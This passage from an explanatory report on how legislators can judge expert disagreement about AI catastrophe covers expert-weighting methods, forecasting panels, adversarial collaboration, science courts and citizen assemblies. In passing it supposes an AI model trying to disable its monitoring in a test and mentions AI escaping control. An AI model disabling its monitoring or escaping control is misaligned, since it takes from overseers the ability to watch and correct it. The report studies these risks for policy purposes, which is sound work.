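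Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, raised this problem and asked whether the scheme rewards experts for answering each question honestly. He removed one test question at a time and used the others to predict it. Weighting did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily happen by chance.

Cooke (2008), in *Response to discussants*, checked half of Clemen's numbers and confirmed them, but argued that the test was biased. Removing a question shifts weight towards the experts who got it wrong, and the new weights are then used to predict that same question. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, illustrate this with a coin that has landed heads and tails equally often. One expert gives heads a probability of 0.8 and the other gives it 0.2, so they have done equally well and deserve equal weight. If the analyst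 removes one of the tails, the first expert gets four times the second's weight, and the weighted forecast gives the missing tail a probability of only 0.32. The same thing happens in reverse when the analyst removes a head.

In his own test, Cooke split the questions in half and used each half to predict the other, and weighting did better in 20 of 26 comparisons. Colson and Cooke later set the weights with 80% of the questions, trying every possible selection, and weighting did better in 26 of 33 studies. With more studies, the count rose to 42 of 49. Lin and Cheng, who like Clemen removed one question at a time, found a significant benefit across 28 studies but no significant benefit when they expanded the set to 40. Colson and Cooke reply that some of Lin and Cheng's figures differ greatly from published results for the same studies.

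How far weighting beats equal weights also depends on what one wants from a forecast. On the held-back questions, the weighted combinations had an average calibration score of 0.43, compared with 0.54 for equal weights. They still did better overall because their ranges were narrower and therefore more informative. Cooke and colleagues think the narrower ranges justify the lower calibration score, since a perfectly calibrated forecaster would average 0.5 and both figures are close to that. An engineer choosing a safety margin would probably agree, but a legislator who mainly fears being surprised by an extreme event might prefer the wider ranges that equal weights give.

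A different test gives stronger evidence that experts really differ. Cooke and colleagues shuffled the answers among the members of each panel a thousand times, creating imaginary experts whose scores could differ only by luck. The real panel's average calibration beat 95% of its shuffled versions in 20 of the 49 studies, compared with the two or three expected if the real experts had been interchangeable.

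Cooke invented the method and helped produce most of this evidence, so a sceptic can fairly ask for more independent tests. But much of the benefit doesn't depend on the weights. Cooke and colleagues found that if organisers average experts' best guesses, the typical error is about 1.65 times as large as with the full method. Asking for ranges and combining them with equal weights removes most of that gap, and the weights reduce the error by only about another tenth. A parliament without a statistician could get most of the improvement by asking every witness for a range.

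Applying the full method to AI catastrophe would be difficult. It needs test questions that resemble the real one, and there has never been an AI catastrophe to ask about. Organisers could ask about near-term quantities such as cybercrime losses or benchmark scores, but it is unclear whether short-run accuracy carries over to long-run risk. The question's format is also a problem, because Cooke's model usually scores ranges for quantities, while the answer to "Will AI kill a tenth of humanity?" is the probability of a single event. Hanea and Nane say that test questions should have exactly the same format as the real ones, and that scoring yes-or-no events takes many more test questions.

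### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The largest regular source of such numbers on AI is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute started in June 2025. It began with more than 300 experts, including computer scientists, economists, people in the AI industry and policy researchers. About 60 *superforecasters* (generalists with a record of accurate forecasts in tournaments) and about 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions. Participants explain their reasoning in writing. The headline figures are medians, so each expert counts equally.

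In the first three rounds, which were mainly about how fast AI would advance and spread, forecasts were very similar across professions. Only 32 of 408 comparisons between professions showed a statistically significant difference, about what chance would produce. Experts disagreed widely within every profession. On these questions at least, a committee would have heard much the same forecasts from economists as from computer scientists.

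The ninth round, held between May 19 and June 10, 2026, was about harm. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports participants' estimates of the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's people within five years. Participants gave estimates for two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or exceeds the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

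| Median expert's probability of an AI catastrophe | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| by 2100 | 2% | 10% |

These figures aren't directly comparable with the 5% median in Grace's 2023 survey of AI researchers, which asked about extinction or permanent disempowerment. A disaster that killed a tenth of humanity would count as neither. People could also lose control of their future without dying, which would count only in Grace's survey.

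Participants also forecast smaller and nearer harms, which are easier to check. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. The superforecasters said 70% and the public 35%. The FBI reported nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses in 2025, and the median expert expected $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. Those cybercrime forecasts could one day serve as the kind of test questions Cooke wants.

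Optimists and pessimists both wrote that faster progress raises the risk by leaving society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a catastrophe would reach the 10% threshold, because some expected smaller disasters to frighten governments into adopting protective rules first. A legislator may find this disagreement more useful than the percentages, since it suggests asking whether the government could act quickly after a smaller disaster.

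To get one overall figure from the table, a lawmaker has to decide how likely each scenario is. Ignoring anything in between, a lawmaker who gives rapid progress a 25% chance gets 0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 2%, or 4% by 2100, while one who gives it a 75% chance gets 8%. The experts' view of how fast AI will advance therefore matters a good deal, and the panel's first attempt to report that view went wrong.

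### A percentage that was not a probability

The panel's first report, in 2025, stated that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030. Critics checked the question and found that the experts had instead read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress and estimated what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each as the best match for what had happened.

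That is a forecast of a vote share. A pollster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote might be 90% sure that the candidate will win, but you can't work out the second number from the first. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance, expects 90% of the panel to recognise it if it happens, and expects 20% to say it happened even if it doesn't. The expert's best estimate of the vote share is 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 36%. The critics also pointed out that a scenario can be the best match of three without fully coming true.

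The institute asked the question indirectly so that it could score the forecasts. People may still disagree in 2030 about whether progress was rapid, but the institute will be able to count the panel's votes. It corrected the report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose "rapid". It also replied that several pieces of evidence supported each of the report's five main findings. The critics accepted this and noted that they were disputing only one of 18 questions. But the correction doesn't fix the answers themselves. At least one superforecaster on the panel admitted to having misread the question, and others probably did too, so it is unclear exactly what the 23% measures. Before quoting a figure like this, a committee's staff should read the question exactly as the experts saw it.

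They should also check when a forecast was made, because it can quickly become outdated. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts from April 20 to May 11. It asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, measured by the time a human expert would need. The median answer was 3.4 hours. On May 8, while the survey was still open, the evaluation group METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had already reached 3 hours and 6 minutes, close to the median forecast for the end of the year.

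### What a single probability hides

Even when a question is well worded, an answer given as a single probability may leave out important information. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argues that one probability mixes randomness with ignorance. "P(doom)" is slang for a person's probability that AI will bring about the end of humanity.

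Lohn gives the example of a six-sided die of which you have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. A sensible estimate of the chance of rolling a star is 1/3, because one of the three sides you have seen has a star. But you have definite evidence of a star on only one of the six sides, and Lohn calls this 1/6 the *belief* in a star. The *plausibility* of a star is 4/6, because you know two sides are blank and the other four have a star or might have one. The gap between 1/6 and 4/6 comes from the three sides you haven't seen. If you saw them all, belief, plausibility and probability would be equal.

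For AI, Lohn proposes that experts divide their confidence into three parts that add up to one: C for certainty that a catastrophe will happen, N for certainty that it won't, and I for ignorance. Belief is then C, plausibility is C + I, and probability is C / (C + N). Two experts who both say 25% may have very different things in mind:

| C, N, I | Probability | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
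| 0.25, 0.75, 0 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 0.001, 0.003, 0.996 | 25% | 0.1% | 99.7% |

Two experts can both put the chance of catastrophe at 25% for different reasons. The first claims to know all the relevant facts and thinks the outcome is a matter of chance, like drawing a spade from a deck of cards. The second knows next to nothing, and the little evidence there is happens to lean 3 to 1 against catastrophe. Paying for research is an obvious response to the second expert's estimate, but it would be a waste of money if the first expert is right, because there would be no relevant facts left to find.

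The same arithmetic can make a large disagreement look smaller. In an earlier study, a group of AI sceptics put the risk of existential catastrophe at 0.1% and a group of worried experts put it at 25%. Lohn shows that, mathematically, both groups could have the same belief in catastrophe, 0.05%, and differ only in how much evidence they see against it. Lohn thinks their stated reasons suggest that their beliefs did differ, but nobody had asked them the question that would settle it.

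Combining several experts' estimates this way is harder. Suppose one expert is 15% certain of catastrophe and another is 20% certain. If they are simply ignorant about the rest, Lohn's method treats their views as two independent pieces of evidence and gives a combined belief of 1 − 0.85 × 0.80, or 32%. If they are instead certain that the rest is no catastrophe, one standard rule gives about 4%. Lohn admits that the choice of rule can produce strange results, and uses a different rule, closer to averaging, for experts who have drawn on the same evidence. A committee should be very wary of the 32% because it assumes independent evidence, and so many people in this field have read the same papers.

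It is also less clear what the new numbers mean. If a forecaster gives many events a 10% chance, anyone can check whether about one in ten happens, but it is much harder to say what would show that a belief of 0.1% was wrong. Cooke (2004) complained that many advocates of alternatives to probability seemed unfamiliar with operational definitions, which say how to measure the thing being defined. Lohn concedes that belief and plausibility may turn out less accurate than probability, but says the main aim is to think and communicate more clearly about risk. Plausibility can also mislead, because it will be high for almost any danger that nobody has studied, including silly ones, so a plausibility of 99.7% is a poor reason to pass a law.

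A committee can get most of the benefit without this arithmetic. Lohn recommends that policymakers keep asking for a probability, but also ask how strong the evidence is that the event will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. A witness who answers "25%, and there is very little evidence either way" tells the committee much more than one who says only "25%".

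## Third view: make opponents test each other's claims

A group of sceptics put the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI at 0.1%, while a group of worried experts put it at 25%. Those estimates show a legislator how far apart the groups are, but not why. On the third view, the legislator should make the two sides work out the reasons together, as these groups tried to do. A novice who can't check an argument can still learn from what informed opponents concede to each other, what they agree would count as evidence, and which questions neither side can answer.

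Opponents concede points reluctantly, and a sceptic who concedes one has probably tried to refute it first. The concession, like an independent expert's agreement, is therefore much stronger evidence than an ally's endorsement.

If both sides agree in advance that a certain result would count against one of them, the novice only has to find out whether it happened, which takes much less expertise than judging the argument. A committee can also use the open questions to decide what research to fund. The most useful are *cruxes*, questions whose answers would change a person's view of the larger dispute.

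Witnesses at an ordinary hearing have little reason to supply any of this. In *Adversarial Collaboration*, a lecture about his own disputes, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman says critics usually caricature a position, refute the weakest argument in the caricature, and announce that nothing is left of the position. He called this "angry science" and proposed *adversarial collaboration* instead, in which opponents work together and agree in advance on what evidence would favor one view over the other.

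### How the procedure works

Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001), in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, published a protocol for adversarial collaboration along with their own attempt at one. They thought the method was new, but printed an *Erratum* (2001) after Edwin Locke told them that he and two colleagues had done something similar in 1988. The psychologists Cory Clark and Philip Tetlock have since developed the idea. In *Keep your enemies close* (2022), they and two co-authors complain that researchers pick definitions that protect their favourite theories, and propose making adversarial collaboration part of peer review. Clark (2022) also puts more emphasis on the first stage, in which the opponents keep redefining their disagreement until everyone accepts the description.

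The combined procedure goes roughly like this:

1. The opponents choose an arbiter they both trust and agree on what they disagree about.
2. Each side says which results would change its mind, at least a little, and how it would interpret results it doesn't expect. The arbiter writes this down, to prevent arguments later about who said what.
3. They design a study together and put the plan on public record before collecting data, which researchers call *preregistration*.
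4. The arbiter controls the data, and may publish with one side if the other refuses to cooperate.
5. Each side may propose one more experiment, since people who dislike a result usually think of a better test.
6. They publish a joint paper with the conclusions they share, followed by short separate statements on whatever they still dispute.

### Linda the bank teller

The 2001 dispute was about a well-known mistake. Kahneman and Amos Tversky had described a fictional woman, Linda, who studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination. Most people thought she was more likely to be a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. That can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Kahneman and Tversky thought people were judging how closely Linda resembled a typical member of each group.

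Ralph Hertwig thought the question's wording caused the mistake. Someone who invites "friends and colleagues" to a party is inviting both groups, so readers might take "bank tellers and feminists" to mean everyone who is either. He expected the mistake to disappear if the question asked how many of 100 people like Linda fitted the description and if it used the clearer phrase "bank tellers and are feminists". Kahneman expected the mistake to persist. Barbara Mellers, the arbiter, collected the data. Separate groups of students estimated each number, so nobody could spot the inconsistency in their own answers.

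| Average estimate out of 100 | Bank tellers | "and" | "and are" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: one extra item to estimate | 24.6 | 39.9 | 40.2 |
| Experiment 2: no extra items | 21.4 | 30.4 | 21.8 |
| Experiment 3: five extra items | 14.3 | 26.4 | 22.8 |

In the first experiment, students estimated how many of the 100 were high school teachers as an extra item. Kahneman was right about Linda, but a similar story about a man called James produced no mistake. Hertwig then proposed dropping the extra item, and the mistake vanished when the question used the words "and are". Kahneman proposed using five extra items, and the mistake came back. None of the three researchers had expected this pattern.

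Hertwig accepted that ambiguous wording was only one cause of the mistake, and Kahneman accepted that people avoid it under some conditions, but they still disagreed about why. *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, a later replication with 1,032 participants, found the mistake again in the Linda problem and no support for the ambiguity explanation. An official can conclude that stating risks as "3 in 100" sometimes prevents errors, depending on what else people have to estimate. This claim is narrower than either side's original one and probably safer to act on.

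### Are conservatives more rigid?

Psychologists have also used the method to study how political ideology relates to rigid thinking. Bowes, Clark and colleagues (2025) brought together people who thought conservatives were more rigid, others who thought left and right were about equally rigid, and others who thought rigidity was greatest at both extremes. They listed 44 measures of rigidity that researchers had used, then discarded any that even one of them considered flawed or biased. The only measure left was how far people change their beliefs when they see evidence.

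For an outsider, this may be the most useful result of the project, and it came before the main studies began. Experts had been drawing conclusions from measures that other serious experts did not accept. The other 43 measures aren't necessarily worthless, since a single veto can eliminate a good one. But anyone who has read that conservatives are rigid now has a good reason to ask how the researchers measured rigidity.

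The team then ran two preregistered studies with 6,181 Americans, who rated how accurate some political statements were on a scale from 0 to 100, read evidence for them, and rated them again. In the second study, liberals moved 14.7 points towards the evidence on average and conservatives 12.8. Across both studies, people who described themselves as one standard deviation more conservative moved about one point less, and people who were one standard deviation more extreme moved 1.0 to 1.5 points less.

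All the camps accepted these numbers, but they expected their colleagues to interpret them differently. Someone who thinks conservatives are more rigid can point out that the difference went in the predicted direction both times, while someone who thinks the two sides are equal can say that one point in a hundred is too small to matter. The team had deliberately not decided beforehand how big a difference would matter. A committee that commissions this kind of work should insist on setting that threshold in advance, or the results will lead to a new argument about whether the difference is important.

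### A contest between theories of consciousness

A much larger project did set pass marks in advance. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) tested two accounts of how the brain produces experience. According to the workspace theory, people become conscious of something when a network that includes the front of the brain broadcasts information about it. According to integrated information theory, consciousness depends on how strongly the parts of a network influence each other, and arises mainly towards the back of the brain. Supporters of both theories agreed to the predictions and the criteria for failure. Researchers with no stake in either theory then recorded the brain activity of 256 people as they looked at faces, objects, letters and meaningless symbols.

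Both theories failed an important test. The workspace theory predicted a burst of activity in the prefrontal cortex when an image appeared and another when it disappeared, but the researchers generally found no second burst. Integrated information theory predicted that areas at the back of the brain would stay synchronised as long as the image was visible, but the synchrony was brief. Each theory also made some correct predictions, and Ferrante and colleagues declined to name a winner.

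### Opponents who won't concede

Before the results were in, Kahneman predicted that the theorists would go back on their commitment to take unwelcome findings seriously. He knew the temptation from experiments with his wife, the psychologist Anne Treisman. They would agree that a certain result would contradict her theory, but within minutes of seeing that result she would have a clever explanation of why it didn't. He did the same when she designed a test of his theory. In his view, the small change that would reconcile a theory with an unwelcome result is hard to think of in advance and much easier to think of once the result is known.

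In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) asked 29 scholars from 13 adversarial collaborations how their projects had gone. About 34% reported some change of belief, 24% reported none, and 41% gave answers too complicated to classify. Nobody said that the results favoured the other side, and five complained that their opponents hadn't changed their minds enough. Nobody who had abandoned a project replied, so these answers cover only the more successful collaborations. Still, 27 of the 29 said they would take part in another, nine of them only under the right conditions.

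Experts who won't change their minds are less of a problem for a legislator than for science, because the legislator isn't trying to convert them. The neuroscientist Anil Seth told Zimmer (2025), who covered the contest for *The New York Times*, that the best hope is "that other people may change their minds". The predictions are on record, and anyone can compare them with what each side said afterwards. Supporters of the workspace theory have since published their own reading of the data, according to *Beyond Cortical Signatures* (2026), and a reader who knows what they agreed to beforehand can treat it with suitable caution. A committee should therefore read the predictions before it hears either side explain the results.

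### Unequal sides

Inviting two opponents to a contest suggests that both have a credible position. In 2023, after the consciousness researchers announced their results, 124 experts signed a letter in which they called integrated information theory pseudoscience and said the experiment hadn't tested the theory's fundamental claims. If they are right, the project gave a weak theory publicity and a respectable opponent. A committee would make the same mistake if it paired a lone dissenter with one representative of a near-unanimous field and didn't tell the public how many experts held each view.

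A joint test is at least harder on a weak side than a hearing, because each side has to make predictions. The committee can also report how many informed people hold each view, with a warning about how many of them share employers or training. These steps won't satisfy anyone who thinks the dissenter shouldn't have been invited, and on a settled question like evolution that objection would be reasonable. But on AI catastrophe, winners of the same prize contradict each other, so leaving either side out would be hard to justify.

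A two-sided contest can also leave out other positions. Zimmer mentions a survey that counted 29 theories of consciousness, and one critic told him that some of the others could have made the same predictions as the two being tested. AI sceptics also disagree among themselves. A test of capabilities could refute those who doubt that AI will ever be able to escape control, but not those who rely on monitoring to catch it.

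### Speed, and some help from AI

These projects are also too slow for most legislators. Kahneman spent six or seven years on one paper with Gary Klein, a psychologist who admired the expert intuitions that Kahneman distrusted. The consciousness contest took about seven years from planning to publication.

AI may shorten the early stages. *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience* (Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, June 2026) describes a dispute about why people overestimate the share of minority faces in a display. The researchers disagreed about whether the error grows when those faces belong to a group that is also a minority where the viewer lives. Language models extracted and organised each camp's claims and drafted experiments to test them. The researchers improved the designs and ran two preregistered studies, which varied the ethnicity of the minority faces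 and of the viewers' communities. The error did grow, and the two camps' confidence in the main hypotheses was closer after they saw the results.

This project ended better than most of the earlier ones, but the AI may not be the reason. Mellers and colleagues did not compare their method with a collaboration run entirely by people, and the dispute was narrow enough for two experiments to address. They also suggest that an AI can make the process seem fairer by acting as an impartial observer, but in a dispute about whether AI is dangerous, both sides would want to know which company built it.

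### The science court

The physicist Arthur Kantrowitz proposed a *science court* for questions that have to be decided on existing evidence. It would hear opposing scientists and publish findings of fact. A US presidential task force that he led worked out a procedure in 1976. Each side's advocate would submit factual statements, and the judges would check that these contained no value judgements. The advocates would cross-examine each other in public about any statement either of them challenged. The court would then publish the facts both sides accepted, the judges' opinions on the rest, and a list of points on which scientists didn't yet know enough.

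The court would recommend no policy. *Science Court Experiment* explains that the court's purpose was to let non-scientists make informed decisions. According to Banks (1980), in *Science Court Proposal in Retrospect*, the judges would be scientists from neighbouring fields, so that they could follow the evidence without having taken part in the dispute. Some ordinary courts now use a milder version of the idea, in which opposing experts testify together. For AI risk, it would be hard to find judges whom both sides accept. Many machine-learning professors already have a public position, though statisticians or safety engineers might be acceptable.

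Critics thought the court was unworkable and that, if it did work, it would interfere with both science and politics. The only serious attempt to hold one was in Minnesota in the late 1970s, over the possible health and safety effects of a high-voltage power line. The attempt failed before the court heard any evidence. The farmers fighting the line also wanted to argue about whether anyone needed it, which a court confined to scientific facts could not consider.

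Kantrowitz thought the restriction was essential. In *The Separation of Facts and Values*, he argues that people depart from science as soon as anyone's values determine which facts they accept. The political theorist Zeynep Pamuk, who wants to revive the science court, rejected such a strict division in Undark's *Zeynep Pamuk on the Case for Creating Science Courts* (2022). The separation is hard to maintain for AI. If "loss of control" means that regaining control would be "extremely costly", someone has to decide which costs are extreme. Two judges who agree on every observation may still disagree about whether a danger is an established fact, because one worries more about false alarms.

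Mazur (1981), in *Separating Disputes Over Facts from Disputes Over Values*, points out another difficulty, which is that harm is easier to prove than safety. If a critic claims that drinking five gallons of apple juice a year is harmful, one convincing demonstration of harm would settle the matter, but judges could find it harmless only by ruling out every possible harm. A court deciding whether an AI system is safe would have the same problem. It would do better with a narrower question, such as whether a particular model tried to disable its monitoring in a particular test, and it could report how confident the judges are instead of ruling the claim true or false. Legislators would still have to decide how much confidence they need before they act.

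## Fourth view: brief a panel of citizens and let it deliberate

How sure a government should be of a danger before it acts depends partly on what people are willing to risk, and experts have no special authority on that. An ordinary opinion poll is a poor way to find out, because most respondents have never heard the arguments. On the fourth view, a legislator should put the question to a *deliberative panel*. This is a group of citizens, usually chosen by lot, who read a briefing, question experts who disagree with one another, discuss the matter and report what they think.

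The citizens are novices too, but they have some advantages over a committee. They have several days, which is probably long enough to learn the half-dozen ideas behind the claim that AI could escape control. They don't have to worry about re-election or donors. A legislator can also use their report to explain a vote. Constituents may listen to forty people who started out knowing as little as they did, even if they don't trust someone who has spent months among experts.

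### Four formats

The Danish Board of Technology, which Denmark's parliament set up to advise on new technologies, began holding *consensus conferences* in 1987. At each one, about fifteen citizens spend two weekends learning about a subject and deciding which questions they want answered. Experts answer the questions in public over several days, and the citizens then write a report they can all accept.

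A *citizens' jury*, which the American political scientist Ned Crosby devised in the early 1970s, is closer to a trial. One or two dozen people hear witnesses for a few days and make recommendations. A *citizens' assembly* is larger, with up to about 150 members, and usually meets over several weekends. Ireland's assembly of 99 citizens recommended ending the country's near-total ban on abortion, and voters agreed in a 2018 referendum.

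James Fishkin, a political scientist at Stanford, began developing the *deliberative poll* in the late 1980s and ran the first one in Britain in 1994, according to Colorado Politics (2026). Its purpose is to measure what a whole population would think if everyone had the time and information to consider a question properly, so the participants don't have to agree on a text. Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Polarization*, describe how the online version works:

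1. Polling firms recruit a representative sample, and the organisers assign people at random to deliberate or to join a control group.
2. Everyone rates a list of proposals, typically from 0 to 10.
3. The deliberators receive a briefing with arguments for and against each proposal. The control group gets nothing.
4. The deliberators discuss the proposals in groups of about 5 to 12. Software gives each speaker up to 45 seconds at a time, and the group votes on when to move on.
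5. Each group writes and ranks questions for a panel of experts.
6. Everyone rates the proposals again.

The control group matters because people change their answers between surveys even when they haven't deliberated. In a 2022 poll on harassment in virtual reality, which covered 32 countries, the variance of answers on the median question fell by 4.0% among the deliberators and by 6.8% in the control group, whose members had only filled in the same survey twice. The drop among the deliberators is therefore not evidence that discussion brings people together.

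The other three formats normally have no control group, so it is harder to tell what the discussion itself changed. In all four, much depends on who prepares the material.

| Format | Who prepares the briefing | Who picks the experts |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus conference | The organisers, with a planning committee | The organisers propose names and the citizens help to choose |
| Citizens' jury | The organisers | The organisers, often with advisers from opposing sides |
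| Citizens' assembly | A secretariat and its expert advisers | Mostly the same people, though members may ask for others |
| Deliberative poll | The organisers, usually with advisers from competing sides | The organisers and those advisers |

An insider community could slant the briefing without anyone acting in bad faith. Suppose a parliament wants a panel on loss of control. The people best able to write the briefing are safety researchers, and most of them are already worried. If the organisers ask the industry's engineers instead, the briefing may treat the subject as science fiction. The citizens will have trouble spotting either slant because they don't know what the writers left out. The Danish format gives some protection because the citizens set the questions and help choose who answers. Organisers could add more by borrowing from adversarial collaboration and having each side write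 half of the briefing and correct the other's account of its position.

### What panels have concluded about AI

In 2023, Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab worked with Meta to run the largest deliberative exercise on AI chatbots to date. According to the lab's *Navigating the Future of AI*, 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States met by video in 166 small groups, and each country had a control group. Participants discussed questions such as whether chatbots should seem human or draw on a user's past conversations, and whether people should be free to have romantic relationships with them.

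Participants came away with a better opinion of AI, especially those who had known little about it, and the views of people who used AI and people who didn't moved closer together. Deliberation seems to account for part of this convergence. In the analysis by Goyal and colleagues, the variance on the median question fell by 9.3% among deliberators and by 5.8% in the control group.

Participants' improved opinion of AI is harder to interpret, because a briefing about chatbots tells people mostly about a product many of them will find useful. In Field's survey of AI professionals, by contrast, respondents who knew more about the ideas behind the safety concerns tended to be more worried. Learning may make people more favourable or more fearful, depending on what they learn about. Meta is also one of several companies that have sponsored this kind of work, and it sells chatbots. *Big Tech-Driven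 Deliberative Projects*, by Malkin and Alnemr, examines projects that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic commissioned as well. A legislator should ask who proposed the questions before relying on the answers.

In October 2025 the same lab, Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, held a national poll on Colorado's Consumer AI Act. *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* reports a sample of 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado, with control groups of 273 and 67. The participants discussed AI in the workplace, healthcare and housing, consumers' rights, and the legal duties of companies that build or use AI systems. The law dealt with algorithms that help make decisions about people, not with systems like ChatGPT. The Colorado sample is small. If half of a random sample supports a proposal, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points for 52 people and 7 for 202, so only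 a very large difference between Colorado and the rest of the country would stand out.

The Colorado General Assembly soon repealed and re-enacted the law's provisions in *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), and Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) describes the result as narrower. A December 2025 executive order had criticised state laws of this kind, and a federal lawsuit had challenged Colorado's on constitutional grounds. A bill that a panel considers in detail can be replaced within a year, which is a reason to ask citizens about principles that will outlast it.

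The Swiss case is the best documented of the three. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes an assembly that the centre, part of a technical university in Lausanne, held in November 2025 for French-speaking Switzerland. The organisers wrote to 7,000 randomly selected people. Of these, 734 completed a survey, and 177 of the respondents were willing to give up four days. A weighted lottery, with replacements for people who dropped out, produced a group of 40.

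The 177 volunteers were somewhat better educated than the other respondents and less often on the political right. The organisers weighted the lottery for age, sex, education and politics, which corrected much of this, and the final group ranged from the far left to the far right. But they could not represent the roughly 90% of people who never answered the letter. Some of those people may not have answered because they felt they knew too little about AI, and a legislator would most like to know how they would react to a long argument.

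On the first day, the citizens heard an introduction to AI from an EPFL professor and talked to two members of parliament. On the second, they questioned experts and sorted their concerns into eight clusters. They cut these to five on the third day, and on the fourth they drafted proposals, voted on them and watched the final wording being worked out on a large screen. Their 20 proposals included a federal office for AI, a tax on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses, a label for works made by humans, and an independent body to audit ethical compliance.

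The centre organised the assembly, paid for part of it and supplied the main expert. One of the proposals is for lasting public funding for AI research, and it names EPFL as one possible recipient. This may not be improper, since the survey's respondents already trusted universities most. The participants also gave EPFL 9.8 out of 11 for neutrality. But a novice can only judge whether an expert seemed fair, and a fair-minded expert may still believe that his own university deserves more money. A parliament that wanted advice on research funding would do better to have someone else run the assembly.

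### The missing panel on catastrophe

These panels dealt mostly with everyday uses of AI, as did later Stanford forums. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *AI Wearables* reports on one such forum, in which 550 people in the United States and India discussed AI-powered wearable devices. No large citizen panel seems to have taken extinction or loss of control as its main subject. The closest was a 2023 exercise in which the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) asked members of the public to help set priorities among AI risks. CIP's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023) found that people wanted regulation, cared more about good governance than about any specific risk, and were wary of relying too much on technology that nobody understands.

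In the Swiss survey, 63% of respondents were very or extremely concerned that AI might become too powerful or uncontrollable, slightly more than the 59% who were that concerned about job losses. Yet the assembly devoted one of its five issues to work and none to loss of control, although its preamble calls for limits on AI's power to decide things by itself. Perhaps the 40 citizens considered the danger and decided that other matters were more urgent. The first day's introductory talk may also have influenced their choice. By the centre's account, it covered the history of AI, how it works, the resources it needs, open models and Swiss projects. Those are sensible topics for a general introduction, but they give listeners little help in thinking about systems that escape control.

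In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), the political theorist Hélène Landemore and Taiwan's former digital minister, Audrey Tang, propose a global citizens' assembly on how fast the most advanced AI should develop. They compare the competing companies and countries to hunters who would all rather catch a stag together, but who each chase a hare for fear that the others will do so first. They argue that the rivals could slow down if each could trust the others to do the same, and that this requires a witness they all believe. An assembly independent of governments and AI companies might qualify if both Washington and Beijing accepted it, but their acceptance would be hard to get.

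A global assembly would take years to organise. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, Landemore suggests a faster first step: using the big chatbots, several of which have about a billion monthly users, to ask people what they want from AI and draft a statement from the answers. She concedes that the users don't represent humanity and that the models' own values could distort the draft. *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* (Weinberg, 2026) adds that AI summaries tend to make people sound more united than they are. If 200 out of 10,000 comments raise a problem that affects one neighbourhood, the software may merge them into a vague general category or drop them. That would be a serious fault on catastrophic risk, where a small minority may hold the most important objection. People also wouldn't talk to each other, which is the main attraction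 of a panel, until the later stages of Landemore's plan.

### Do people change their minds for good reasons?

A change in the panel's opinion is useful to a legislator only if it comes from what the members learned. They might instead have copied a confident member or moderated their views to be polite.

Goyal and colleagues looked for signs of this in the 2022 and 2023 forums. If everyone in a room simply edges towards the average, the person who liked a proposal most at the start will still like it most at the end. If people really reconsider, some of them should change places. The researchers measured this with Kendall's τ, which takes every pair of participants and compares their order before and after:

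τ = (share of pairs in the same order) − (share of pairs in reverse order)

A value of 1 means that nobody changed places. On the median question in the 2023 chatbot forum, τ was 0.327 for deliberators and 0.385 for the control group, who answered twice without deliberating. Since the two shares add up to 1, about 34% of the pairs of deliberators changed places, compared with 31% of the pairs in the control group. The difference appeared on 41 of 44 questions, but it is small, so most of the reshuffling would have happened without any discussion.

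To find out what changed people's opinions, the same researchers studied a 2021 event at which 617 participants from 38 American colleges and universities discussed elections, climate policy and the economy. A language model rated 6,232 of their statements for how much they supported the proposal, how new they were and how well the speakers justified them. On the ten-point scale, support for the proposal rose by about 1.6 points more in groups whose statements were all supportive than in groups whose statements were neutral on average. That gap was about 2.1 points in groups that scored one point above average for justification, on a scale from 1 to 5, and about 1.1 points in groups that scored one point below average. Novelty made no detectable difference.

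In this study, "justification" meant that a statement included "examples or anecdotes to support the speaker's point". A story about a cousin who lost money to an AI scam would count, and so would an account of a film about killer robots. The study therefore shows that people respond to claims with some support, but it can't show that they respond to sound arguments. The event also had no control group, and some speakers may have been expressing views that the briefing had already changed. However, the pattern also held among people who said nothing about the proposal in question, so this can't fully explain the result.

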